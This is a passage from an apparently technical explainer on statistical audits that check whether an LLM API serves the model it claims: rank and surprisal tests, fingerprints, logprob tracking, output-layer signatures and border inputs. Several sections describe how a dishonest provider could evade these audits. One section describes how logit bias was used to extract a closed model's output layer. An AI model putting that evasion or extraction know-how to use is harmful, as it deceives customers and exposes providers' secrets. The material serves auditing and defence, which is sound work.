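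The auditor sends the API 100 prompts taken from real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and asks for one answer to each. The auditor's own copy of the model then writes 100 answers to each prompt. Every answer, whether from the API or the copy, gets a score called the log-rank. At each position in the answer, the copy ranks its whole vocabulary from most to least probable, and the auditor records the rank of the token that actually appears. The score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks, so more surprising text scores higher. For example, an answer whose four tokens ranked 1st, 1st, 3rd and 2nd scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0.69) / 4 = 0.45.

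For each prompt the auditor then finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 local ones:

*r*ᵢ = (number of local answers with a lower score + *U* × number with an equal score) / 100,

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint runs the reference model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the line, so over many prompts the *r*ᵢ should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that. It sorts the *n* values and adds up squared gaps:

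ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

With four prompts and values of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, ω² is 0.02, below the 5% threshold of roughly 0.45. With values of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, ω² is 0.61, which is above the threshold because every answer was more surprising than most of the reference model's own answers.

Zhu and colleagues plot power against the share of requests diverted, from 0 to 1, and report the area under the curve. This is not the AUC used to compare scores. A test that flags 5% of cases at random would score 0.05. Against 4-bit copies of three small models, the rank test scored 0.39 for Gemma, 0.64 for Llama and 0.59 for Mistral. The MMD test scored 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50 with the same 100 API calls, though Gao and colleagues used more than twice as many calls. Against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test scored 0.05 each, no better than flagging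 at random. Hidden system prompts meant to remove a model's safety restraints were much easier to detect, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90.

The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting. On one commercial endpoint for Mistral, the MMD test rejected in every trial and the rank test in 19%. The endpoint left off the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. With the space restored, the MMD test rejected in 21% of trials.

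If a fraction *r* of the answers comes from a substitute, the distribution of ranks moves away from even by *r* times as much as it would under full substitution. The statistic squares that gap, so the number of calls needed grows as 1/*r*², as before. The rank test gets more information from each call, but it shifts work to the auditor, who has to generate 10,000 local answers for every 100 calls.

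### Counting the answers that stand out

Both tests dilute the evidence from a few odd answers across the whole batch. But if 30% of the substitute's answers contain something the claimed model would practically never write, a single such answer is enough to catch the provider, and the number of requests needed to get one grows as 1/*r*.

| Share of requests diverted | Squared distance left | Answers for the power that 250 give against full replacement | Requests for a 95% chance of one telltale answer |
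|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 250 | 9 |
| 50% | 25% | 1,000 | 19 |
| 20% | 4% | 6,250 | 49 |
| 10% | 1% | 25,000 | 99 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 100,000 | 199 |

Zhang and colleagues, who built the audit called IRIS, prove that both kinds of growth occur. The number of answers needed grows as 1/*r* when a good share of the substitute's answers are ones the claimed model would almost never give. When the two models write much the same things, the number grows as 1/*r*² for every test. The last column of the table is therefore a best case, and endpoints that serve the claimed model also produce the occasional strange answer.

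*API-TAIL*, an October 2026 preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, builds a test on this idea. The auditor sends 200 different prompts, keeps one answer to each, and runs the claimed model over the returned text without generating anything. At every position the model gives a probability for the token that appeared, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal. The model's probabilities also determine how large the surprisal should be on average, *H*, and its variance, σ². The score of an answer with *L* tokens is its total excess surprisal in units of standard deviation:

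*z* = Σₜ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜσₜ²)

In the three-token vocabulary used earlier, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, so the expected surprisal is 0.83 and the variance is 0.42. If the probabilities stay the same for 30 tokens, a typical honest answer has 20 As, 7 Bs and 3 Cs and scores 0.07. An answer with 12 As, 10 Bs and 8 Cs scores 3.7.

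An honest provider that samples at a higher temperature than the auditor expected would push up every score. The test therefore finds the temperature between 0.30 and 1.80 that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero, and rescores everything at that temperature. This removes a shift shared by the whole batch, but a minority of substituted answers changes the fitted temperature only slightly. On one set of short answers, substituting 10% of them raised it from 0.50 to 0.57. Without the temperature fit, power in the main comparison dropped to zero for three of the four combinations of claimed model and answer length.

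Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold, which is set by simulating honest audits across the legitimate configurations described earlier. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about 0.3 honest answers in 200 would exceed 3. The actual thresholds were between 5 and 8, because real settings such as repetition penalties give some honest answers high scores. These higher thresholds make small diversions harder to detect. With a threshold of 7 and 10% of requests diverted, 20 answers come from the substitute, and at least 8 of them must score above 3 unless honest answers make up part of the count. With 5% diverted, at least 8 of 10 must do so.

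Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B-it. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 0.069. They judged honesty from the providers' own descriptions and a short check that the endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so a provider that lied about its weights could have been classed as honest. To simulate dishonest endpoints, they mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the claimed model. The table gives the test's power when 10% of 200 requests were diverted to a substitute. Short answers were limited to 30 tokens and generated at a fixed temperature, while long answers were limited to 400 tokens and generated with the provider's default settings.

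| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
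| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. All three exceptions involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, which a provider could easily leave running. Doubling the budget to 400 requests raised power from 0.33 to 0.62 in one of these settings and from 0.42 to 0.71 in another. It did not help in the third, where power started at zero and stayed at or below 0.07 even with a quarter of requests diverted. The test could detect the same release from another host on long answers, so how the developer's platform serves it must matter. The platform's default settings may keep the model to predictable wording that is also likely under the newer release, but Mei and colleagues don't give a reason.

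The two older tests that missed every 10% diversion in the previous section were adapted versions. The matched MMD test, for instance, used two answers per prompt, while Gao and colleagues used ten. A separate run with ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, closer to the original design, also scored zero against two substitutes at diversions of up to 25%. These results come from a preprint evaluating competing tests, so they deserve some caution, although the *r*² formula predicts similar results.

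One audit cost under 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a single GPU. The auditor needs the model's weights, however, because the method uses probabilities for the whole vocabulary. When Mei and colleagues kept only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, the test's power on long Qwen answers fell from 0.69 to 0.08.

### When the endpoint returns very little

Some audits have to work from a word or two, because of cost or because the product returns little else. Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* fingerprints language models using the fact that they are bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 in all 30 attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47, and GPT-4o varied between 42, 37 and 57. Bruckner sent ten such requests (numbers, letters, colours, animals, a coin flip and so on) to 165 models in four languages.

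The distance between two models is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If two models each return 42 half the time, and one otherwise returns 37 and the other 57, the divergence is 0.5. The auditor averages the divergence over the requests and rejects the claimed identity if the average is too large. At the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, both rates were 7.3% with all 40 combinations of request and language, and 10.6% with eight combinations, which take about 120 one-word queries. Collecting data on all 165 models cost $34.44.

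Those error rates come from a fairly easy test. Each honest trial compared two halves of one model's samples, collected through the same mix of hosts, and each dishonest trial used some other model from the catalogue, not a quantized copy of the claimed one. When Bruckner took the reference from a different host, the AUC dropped from 0.971 to 0.880. In 10 of 34 cases where two hosts served the same named model, the hosts differed by more than some pairs of entirely different models do. He says these deviations could have innocent causes. The method also excludes every endpoint that always reasons before it answers, including a number of leading models. He hasn't yet tested whether the fingerprint survives rewording of the requests, which the defence against a provider that recognises the prompts depends on.

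IRIS uses longer random strings, such as 16 coin flips or eight digits, and handles partial substitution directly. Zhang and colleagues first collect strings from a trusted reference endpoint and from a library of possible substitutes, and train a classifier to tell them apart. A string that the classifier finds sufficiently unlike the reference counts as a "tell". From the share of tells in honest output, α, and in the substitute's output, *q*, they can calculate before contacting the suspect how many queries the audit will need. Afterwards they estimate the diverted share as

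(*f* − α) / (*q* − α),

where *f* is the share of tells the suspect returned. If α is 2%, *q* is 52% and 17 of 100 strings are tells, the estimate is 0.15 / 0.50, or 30%.

With 80 queries and 30% of requests diverted, IRIS had an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017. These figures cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models that Zhang and colleagues tried. They excluded the other 54 because the fingerprints were too close, and several of those pairs came from one family, such as two Qwen3 models. A provider trying to save money unnoticed would probably try such similar substitutes first. The audit also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving the same open-weight model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to differences in precision and low-level software. An auditor who used one host as the reference would therefore be likely to flag other hosts even when they served the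 same model.

Wang and colleagues designed AgentProv for products in which the model mostly acts through tools. When a model calls a tool, the serving software often discards the accompanying text and passes on only the structured call, so text tests have little to examine. AgentProv records which tools the model chooses across repeated requests and compares the distribution with the claimed model's, using an MMD and a permutation test. If one model searches the web on 70% of runs of a request and another on 40%, the gap is evidence of which model is being served. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of models that Wang and colleagues evaluated. When a provider had added its own system prompt to the right model, the test raised a false alarm 7% of the time, far less often than the text tests described in the opening section. The *r*² formula should apply here too, making a provider that diverts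 a tenth of its requests as hard to detect as with any other MMD test.

Endpoints that hide their reasoning and return a summary of it are even harder to test, since Bruckner's method excludes those that cannot switch reasoning off. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* uses the summary as evidence. This evidence is weaker if a separate model writes the summary, because a provider could run a cheaper model underneath and keep the same summariser, which would preserve much of the style that an auditor compares.

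### What a pass tells the auditor

How much an auditor should trust a host that passes depends on the test's power to detect the likely substitute. Suppose one host in ten diverts 10% of its Qwen3.8-27B traffic to the previous release. Passing Mei and colleagues' audit on short answers lowers the chance that a given host is cheating from 10% to about 7%, and passing on long answers lowers it to about 3%. But if the hosts run the old release the way the developer's platform does, passing the long-answer audit leaves the chance at 10%.

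The formulas above assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer and diverts each request independently. These assumptions can fail in ordinary ways. With "sticky" routing, as in the Anthropic incident, one customer may always reach the substitute and another never. If 10% of accounts are diverted this way, an auditor with one account has a 10% chance of detecting it, however many requests they send, so they would do better to spread the requests over many accounts. A host might also store an answer and return it when the same prompt comes in again, which would make a model with random output look deterministic. Bruckner checked for this by looking for identical answers that came back suspiciously fast, and found no sign of it.

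Deliberately evading an audit takes more effort, and how much depends on the audit's design. Model equality testing repeats each prompt, which is easy to detect. The rank test and API-TAIL send each prompt once and can use prompts from real conversations, so a filter for unusual prompts has little to detect. But a provider that knows how answers are scored can try to keep their scores within the normal range. Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider could send the claimed model only those prompts where a substitute's answer would look atypical, and they haven't tested their method against this. API-TAIL has a similar weakness. The claimed model can score a finished answer in one pass, which takes much less compute than generating it token by token. A provider could have the substitute write each answer, score it exactly as the auditor would, and use the claimed model instead whenever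 *z* is above 3.

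## Testing with log probabilities

A server computes log probabilities before it draws a token, so they are free of the sampling noise that makes text tests require many queries. They still vary slightly between identical requests because of server noise. This noise is a serious problem when the auditor checks that an endpoint serves the claimed model by comparing its log probabilities with ones computed from the reference weights. It is a small problem when the auditor only checks whether the endpoint has changed, by comparing its log probabilities with those it returned earlier.

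### Comparing an endpoint with reference weights

The auditor asks the endpoint for an answer with log probabilities, then feeds the prompt and that answer to a trusted copy of the model. The copy computes a log probability for each token in the answer without generating any text, so the two sets of numbers cover the same tokens. If the endpoint runs the reference weights, the two sets should nearly agree.

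Cai and colleagues found that the log probabilities of the same model did not match exactly across different serving software and types of GPU. They called log probabilities the strongest of the software methods in the first version of their paper, from April 2025, but wrote in the revised abstract, from September 2025, that methods using them "are defeated by inherent inference nondeterminism in production environments".

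Suppose the auditor's copy of the model gives token A a log probability of -0.41. An honest provider with different GPUs from the auditor's returns -0.43 on average, a provider serving 8-bit weights returns -0.45, and single readings from either scatter by about 0.015. Averaging ten readings cuts the scatter to about 0.005, which is enough to show that both providers differ from the copy. Collecting more readings only makes the honest provider's difference more certain, because averaging removes the scatter but leaves the constant offset between the two machines. The auditor has to set the threshold above the offsets that honest providers show, and if those reach 0.04, the 8-bit provider passes.

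A provider would still fail the test if it served a different model that gave A a log probability of -1.5. The objection is therefore strong for substitutions that change log probabilities about as much as honest servers differ from one another, as careful quantization often does. The revised abstract doesn't distinguish these substitutions from cruder ones, for which "defeated" seems too strong.

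### Comparing an endpoint with its own past

Logprob tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, detects changes to a model without access to its weights. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The auditor repeats this several times and compares the results with a sample from an earlier date. Almost any prompt should work, because most changes to a model alter all of its weights. Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts and found that the longest, at 33 tokens, scored only about one percentage point of AUC better than the shortest.

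In repeated queries of "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, each token's log probability fluctuated around a stable average, so the test compares averages. In the following example, which uses invented scatter, an auditor collects four readings, A's logit drops from 2 to 1.9, and the auditor collects four more.

| Reading | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, 1 | -0.40 | -1.42 | -2.43 |
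| Before, 2 | -0.42 | -1.40 | -2.39 |
| Before, 3 | -0.41 | -1.43 | -2.41 |
| Before, 4 | -0.41 | -1.39 | -2.41 |
| *Average before* | *-0.41* | *-1.41* | *-2.41* |
| After, 1 | -0.45 | -1.33 | -2.33 |
| After, 2 | -0.43 | -1.35 | -2.36 |
| After, 3 | -0.44 | -1.32 | -2.34 |
| After, 4 | -0.44 | -1.36 | -2.33 |
| *Average after* | *-0.44* | *-1.34* | *-2.34* |

The test statistic is the average absolute gap between the two sets of averages:

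*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*ā*ᵢ(before) − *ā*ᵢ(after)|

where *n* is the number of tokens. Here it is (0.03 + 0.07 + 0.07) / 3 = 0.057. The auditor then runs a permutation test on the eight readings, as in model equality testing. The original split gives 0.057 and none of the other 34 gives more than 0.042, so the p-value is 1 in 35, or 2.9%. Eight one-token requests have done what took thousands of sampled answers.

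If an API returns only the top 20 tokens, a token near the bottom of the list can appear in one reading and be missing from the next. The auditor then assigns the missing token the lowest log probability in the second reading, since its true value can't be higher. This understates how far the token has fallen, which makes the test conservative.

### How small a change the method can detect

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of altered models. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each, 290 in all. They trained some variants for another 1 to 512 steps, either updating all the weights or using LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model. In others, they set a fraction of the weights to zero (pruning) or added random noise to the weights. To imitate a busy server, they mixed their prompts with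 other people's queries in each batch.

One experiment compared logprob tracking with model equality testing and with accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. Each test used ten samples per prompt from each version of the model.

| Method | AUC over all variants (95% interval) | Tokens per test, in and out | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
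| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so there is only modest evidence that logprob tracking is more accurate overall. But it is far cheaper and better at detecting the smallest changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when pruning had removed only a thousandth of the weights, while the algebra questions needed a sixteenth of the weights to be removed and model equality testing needed half. It could also detect a single step of ordinary further training. All three methods struggled with LoRA, which changes the weights much less. In the smallest model, one LoRA step changed them about 1/3,000 as much as one ordinary step.

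The prices are based on GPT-4.1's rates and one round of requests an hour. The $0.14 a year covers a single one-token request each hour, so an auditor who wants ten new readings has to wait ten hours after a change. Collecting all 20 readings every hour would cost just under $3 a year, compared with about $2,900 for model equality testing on the same schedule.

The TinyChange benchmark includes no quantized copies or swaps to another model, the substitutions customers are most likely to worry about. A swap should be easier to detect than one step of training, but the benchmark doesn't test this. It also leaves out very large models and mixture-of-experts models, whose log probabilities may vary more from batch to batch.

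### What 189 endpoints did over four months

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 commercial endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. This gave them a combined 42.8 years of observation, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. The usual 5% false-alarm rate would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms, so they used a much stricter rule. Each hour they compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them, and recorded a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

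A value of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, nearly 18 times the shift in the worked example. The field study therefore targeted large jumps and would have missed most of the small changes in TinyChange. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 appeared on free endpoints whose paid versions also changed, so there were slightly fewer separate events.

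Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because the weights are public. The mix of endpoints explains part of this. OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which mainly sell closed models, had 3 changes in 11.3 years of observation, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years. The rates still differ, at about 0.3 changes a year against 1.1, though the difference could reflect the practices of a few hosts. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year. OpenAI had no detected change on 19 endpoints.

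Nobody outside the providers knows what the changes were. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one case at Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means a superficial change to the tokenizer. Other jumps may have come from new GPUs, new serving software or a hidden prompt. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose all such changes because each can make research harder to reproduce, but a jump is not evidence that a provider has cheated.

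Logprob tracking therefore doesn't refute Cai and colleagues' objection. It works because both samples come from the same endpoint. If a provider's GPUs always lower a token's log probability by 0.02, the offset is in both samples and cancels. An auditor who used the same test to compare the endpoint with reference weights on another machine would reintroduce the offset, and a more sensitive test would flag honest hosts more often. The TinyChange results don't address this problem, since the original and altered models ran with the same software on the same kind of GPU. Chauvin and colleagues have shown that an auditor can detect a change despite noise, but not whether the endpoint ever served the claimed model. They suggest using the method as a cheap alarm that triggers more expensive checks.

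The test can miss some changes. A provider can shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which may not affect the first token. The test can also miss a provider that sends only some requests to a substitute model. If 10% of requests are diverted, the averages move by a tenth of the full difference, so full substitution would have to shift them by about 10 for the diversion to cross the field study's threshold of 1.0. An auditor looking for partial substitution would do better to examine single readings, because each one comes entirely from one model and a diverted request should stand out from its neighbours.

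### Whether the numbers belong to the answer

All of these comparisons are valid only if the reported log probabilities come from the model that wrote the answer, and nothing guarantees that they do. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, run the claimed model over the finished text in one pass, and return the claimed model's log probabilities, which would match those from the auditor's reference copy.

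This trick could still expose the provider on a long answer, because the claimed model would assign the text an unusually low probability, which is the evidence API-TAIL looks for. A one-token probe gives almost no text to test, and generating one token with the claimed model takes very little compute. A provider that recognises the prompt "x" can also store an old reply and return it. Chauvin and colleagues accept that providers can evade their method in these ways, but argue that a provider caught doing so would suffer more than one that had failed to announce an update.

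Reported log probabilities can also mislead when the provider isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of how to protect exercises against AI cheating, notes that an API may rescale the probabilities of the displayed tokens to add up to 1, or choose tokens in a way that the reported probabilities don't reflect. If an API displays only A and B from the three-token example and rescales them, their log probabilities become -0.31 and -1.31 instead of -0.41 and -1.41. An auditor can allow for rescaling by comparing the difference between the two log probabilities, which is 1 in both cases.

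To check whether the reported numbers describe the text, the auditor can send the same prompt many times and count the answers. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, treat an endpoint's log probabilities as something the provider controls and don't use them in their main test. They take probabilities only from a trusted reference. From the endpoint under test they collect repeated short answers to fixed prompts, sort them into categories chosen in advance, and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the observed frequencies *q* are from the reference probabilities *p*:

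KL = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions match. An estimate from a finite number of answers comes out above zero even for an honest endpoint, so the researchers simulate honest endpoints and subtract the average result. This correction matters a lot when the change to the model is small. For example, lowering A's logit from 2 to 1.9 produces a true divergence of about 0.001, while chance alone produces about 0.01 when an auditor draws 100 answers from three options.

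Three of the hosted DeepSeek services in the study also returned log probabilities. For these, the divergence computed from text was close to the one computed from the reported log probabilities, so the providers' numbers were consistent with their text. But three services is a small sample, and checking the numbers by counting answers requires the many queries that log probabilities were supposed to avoid. If an endpoint reports a probability of 0.665 for A but samples it at 0.643, the auditor needs about 3,500 answers for an 80% chance of noticing, though a larger forgery would take fewer.

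Wu and colleagues add a test for providers whose servers are usually right but occasionally wrong. The endpoint writes 500 tokens, and the reference model scores their surprisal much as in API-TAIL. The auditor repeats this in separate runs and examines both the typical and the worst ones. Across seven services with 20 runs each, both this measure and the average divergence had little association with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of long computer tasks, services with pronounced bad runs had lower pass rates when the model had more work to do. Seven services are too few to establish the cause, but one bad stretch could plausibly do more harm in a long chain of actions than in a single exam answer.

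### A signature in the output layer

The final layer of a language model limits which sets of log probabilities the model can produce at all, and an auditor can use that limit to identify it. At each step the model turns its input into a list of numbers called the hidden state, *r*, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, *W*, to get the logits:

*z* = *Wr*

Some models also add a fixed list of numbers to the result. In Llama 3 8B, the hidden state has 4,096 entries and there are 128,256 logits, so every set of logits is a combination of the same 4,096 columns of *W*. The possible outputs fill only a thin slice, or subspace, of the space of all lists of 128,256 numbers.

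For example, suppose a model has three tokens, A, B and C, a hidden state of one number, *r*, and an output layer *W* of (2, 1, 0). The logits are then 2*r*, *r* and 0, so the gap between A and B always equals the gap between B and C, whatever the prompt. Converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from each, so the gaps don't change. Log probabilities of -0.41, -1.41 and -2.41 fit this model because both gaps are 1. An endpoint that returns -0.17, -2.17 and -3.17 can't be running this output layer because the gaps are 2 and 1.

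For comparison with reference weights, checking whether the outputs lie in the subspace defined by *W* works better than comparing the raw numbers. Rounding in the earlier layers changes *r* but not *W*, so the outputs stay in the subspace unless rounding in the last multiplication moves them out. The check would miss a hidden prompt, further training that freezes the output layer, or quantization that skips it, because none of these changes *W*.

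In 2024, two research groups worked out how to recover a closed model's subspace. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated that the hidden state of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had about 4,096 entries. They proposed using the subspace to identify which model had produced an output and to distinguish different kinds of update. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the output layers of two older OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates. The same procedure also gives the size of the hidden state, because once an attacker has collected more sets of logits than the hidden state has entries, each new set is a combination of those already collected.

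Both groups needed far more log probabilities than an API displays, and they could get them through logit bias, a feature that lets customers add a number to a chosen token's logit. Suppose an API shows only the top two tokens, A and B, so C is hidden. The attacker adds 5 to C's logit, and the API now reports log probabilities of -0.07 for C and -3.07 for A. C is ahead by 3, so without the added 5 its logit is 2 below A's. The attacker can repeat this for the whole vocabulary. If the API displays 20 tokens and one is always the reference token, each request reveals 19 others, so a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens takes 6,751 requests.

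A customer who already has *W* from published weights needs log probabilities for only 4,098 tokens, which takes 216 requests. The hidden state contributes 4,096 unknowns and the softmax one more, so 4,098 values can reveal a mismatch with the claimed model. However, each request runs in a different batch, which brings back some of the server noise.

The feature also exposed trade secrets, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack. If logit bias no longer affects the reported log probabilities, an auditor can't use it to find the log probability of a token outside the displayed list. The auditor can then use the signature only if the provider returns thousands of log probabilities per token, which few providers have a reason to do.

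*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signature that is harder to forge than the subspace. Many models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last multiplication, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. The output layer stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid inside the subspace, and valid outputs lie on its surface. Anyone who knows the subspace can invent numbers that lie in it, but inventing numbers on the ellipsoid requires knowing its shape. A 4,096-dimensional ellipsoid has about 8.4 million unknown coefficients, and the researchers judged extracting it from a production-sized model infeasible. Checking for the ellipsoid would stop a reseller from forging a closed model's output, but the auditor would need the developer to supply the ellipsoid. A company hosting an open-weight model could still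 forge outputs because it has the weights.

### Which APIs still return log probabilities

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-token request to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Azure and Fireworks returned them for the top 5 tokens, xAI for the top 8 and the others for the top 20. Providers sometimes add support. Nebius returned no log probabilities when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025, but later that year Chauvin and colleagues were using them to track 36 of its endpoints.

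Among the leading closed models, access has mostly narrowed. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what each release returns.

| Model | Release | Log probabilities | Most tokens per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | December 2025 and March 2026 | In some configurations | 5 |
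| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | November 2025 and February 2026 | No | – |
| All Claude models | – | Never | – |

A model may return fewer log probabilities than its provider's general documentation suggests. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a study of watermarks, lists the documented limits on how many tokens' log probabilities an API returns at each position. The limit is 20 for OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and 5 for supported models in Alibaba's Qwen family. The study warns that some endpoints for reasoning models may be more restrictive. Despite Google's documented limit, Hsiao found that its models from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards return no log probabilities, so an auditor should send a test request to the exact endpoint.

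Providers can also block the cheapest form of the test, which requests one output token, while still returning log probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. This multiplies the output cost of logprob tracking by 16, to about $2 a year, which is still a small expense for an auditor watching one endpoint.

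### Border inputs, which need no log probabilities

An auditor who gets only text can still detect small changes cheaply by choosing the prompt carefully. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the most likely first token of the answer. At a very low temperature, the model picks between tied tokens at random, and a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie.

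This happens because the softmax divides the logits by the temperature *T*, which makes the ratio of two tokens' probabilities exp(gap / *T*), where the gap is the difference between their logits. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and a change to the model opens a gap of 0.05. At temperature 1, the favoured token's share rises from 50% to 51.2%, and an auditor needs about 25,000 answers from each version to detect the change. At temperature 0.01, its share rises to 99.3%. If the auditor sends ten requests and flags the endpoint when all ten return the same token, the test catches the change 93% of the time and raises a false alarm 0.2% of the time.

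Lowering the temperature helps only if there is a tie. For two tokens with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the strength of the evidence in one request, measured as a squared signal-to-noise ratio for a small change in the gap, is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) / *T*²

| Temperature | Two tokens tied | One token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | Practically 0 |

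If two tokens tie, *p* stays at one half, and dividing by *T*² makes the evidence grow without limit as *T* approaches 0. If one token leads, *p* approaches 1 so quickly that the numerator shrinks faster than *T*², and the model gives the same answer before and after the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version for any number of tokens. For almost every direction in which the weights could move, the evidence goes to infinity if at least two tokens share the highest logit and to zero if only one has it.

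The B3IT method finds border inputs by trial and error. The auditor sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature the API allows and keeps those that return more than one distinct token. A prompt with an even two-way tie passes this filter 75% of the time. For most of the production APIs tested, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests. Ties are surprisingly common, and coarse rounding may explain some of them. In the bfloat16 format, representable numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two leading logits that differ slightly can round to the same value.

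After the search, the auditor samples each border input repeatedly and records which tokens the API returns, then repeats the requests later and compares the results. On TinyChange, B3IT performed about as well as methods that read log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest text-only method. Chauvin and colleagues also tried it on 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models at 34 providers, including many endpoints where logprob tracking can't be used.

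Like logprob tracking, the method detects changes but doesn't identify the model. It also works only if the provider obeys the temperature setting, which some endpoints ignore. At temperature 0, a server doesn't choose randomly between tied tokens. Rounding differences between batches may determine which one it picks, so the proportions could shift with server load while the weights stay the same. An auditor would want to collect the first sample at several times of day before treating a shift as a change in the model.

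Border inputs could help detect partial substitution, because an unchanged model at very low temperature should return only the tied tokens. If the first sample of outputs for a prompt contained only "the" and "a", a single later "this" is suspicious. The number of requests needed to see one grows as 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of requests diverted to the substitute. The auditor needs several border inputs, because the test works only on prompts where the substitute prefers a token outside the tie.

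## Replaying responses with shared seeds, fingerprints and proofs

Every method so far needs only an endpoint that answers requests. A provider that wants customers to be able to check its service can also disclose the random numbers used to generate each answer, or send a few numbers from inside the model along with the text. Neither requires special hardware. The auditor then replays the answer by running the claimed model over the returned text to check whether the model could have produced it. A provider that won't share its weights can instead attach a cryptographic proof that it used them.

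### Replay with a shared seed

Text tests need many answers because each token is a random draw, but servers compute the random numbers for these draws from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence. An auditor who knows the seed can work out which token the claimed model should have picked at each step.

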